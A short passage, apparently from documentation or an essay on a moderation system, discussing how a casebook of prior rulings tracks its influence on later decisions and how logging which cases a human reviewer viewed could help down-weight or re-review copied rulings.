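The casebook counts how many later posts each case has been used to decide, so a manager can see where a mistake would do the most damage. Its influence on human reviewers is harder to trace. Moderation API describes the reviewer's tab as reading from the casebook without writing to it, so a ruling is apparently stored in the same form whether or not the reviewer had the tab open. If the software recorded which cases were on the reviewer's screen, it could give less weight to rulings that might be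 copies of earlier ones. It could also send those rulings for review if the organisation later overruled the case they had followed.
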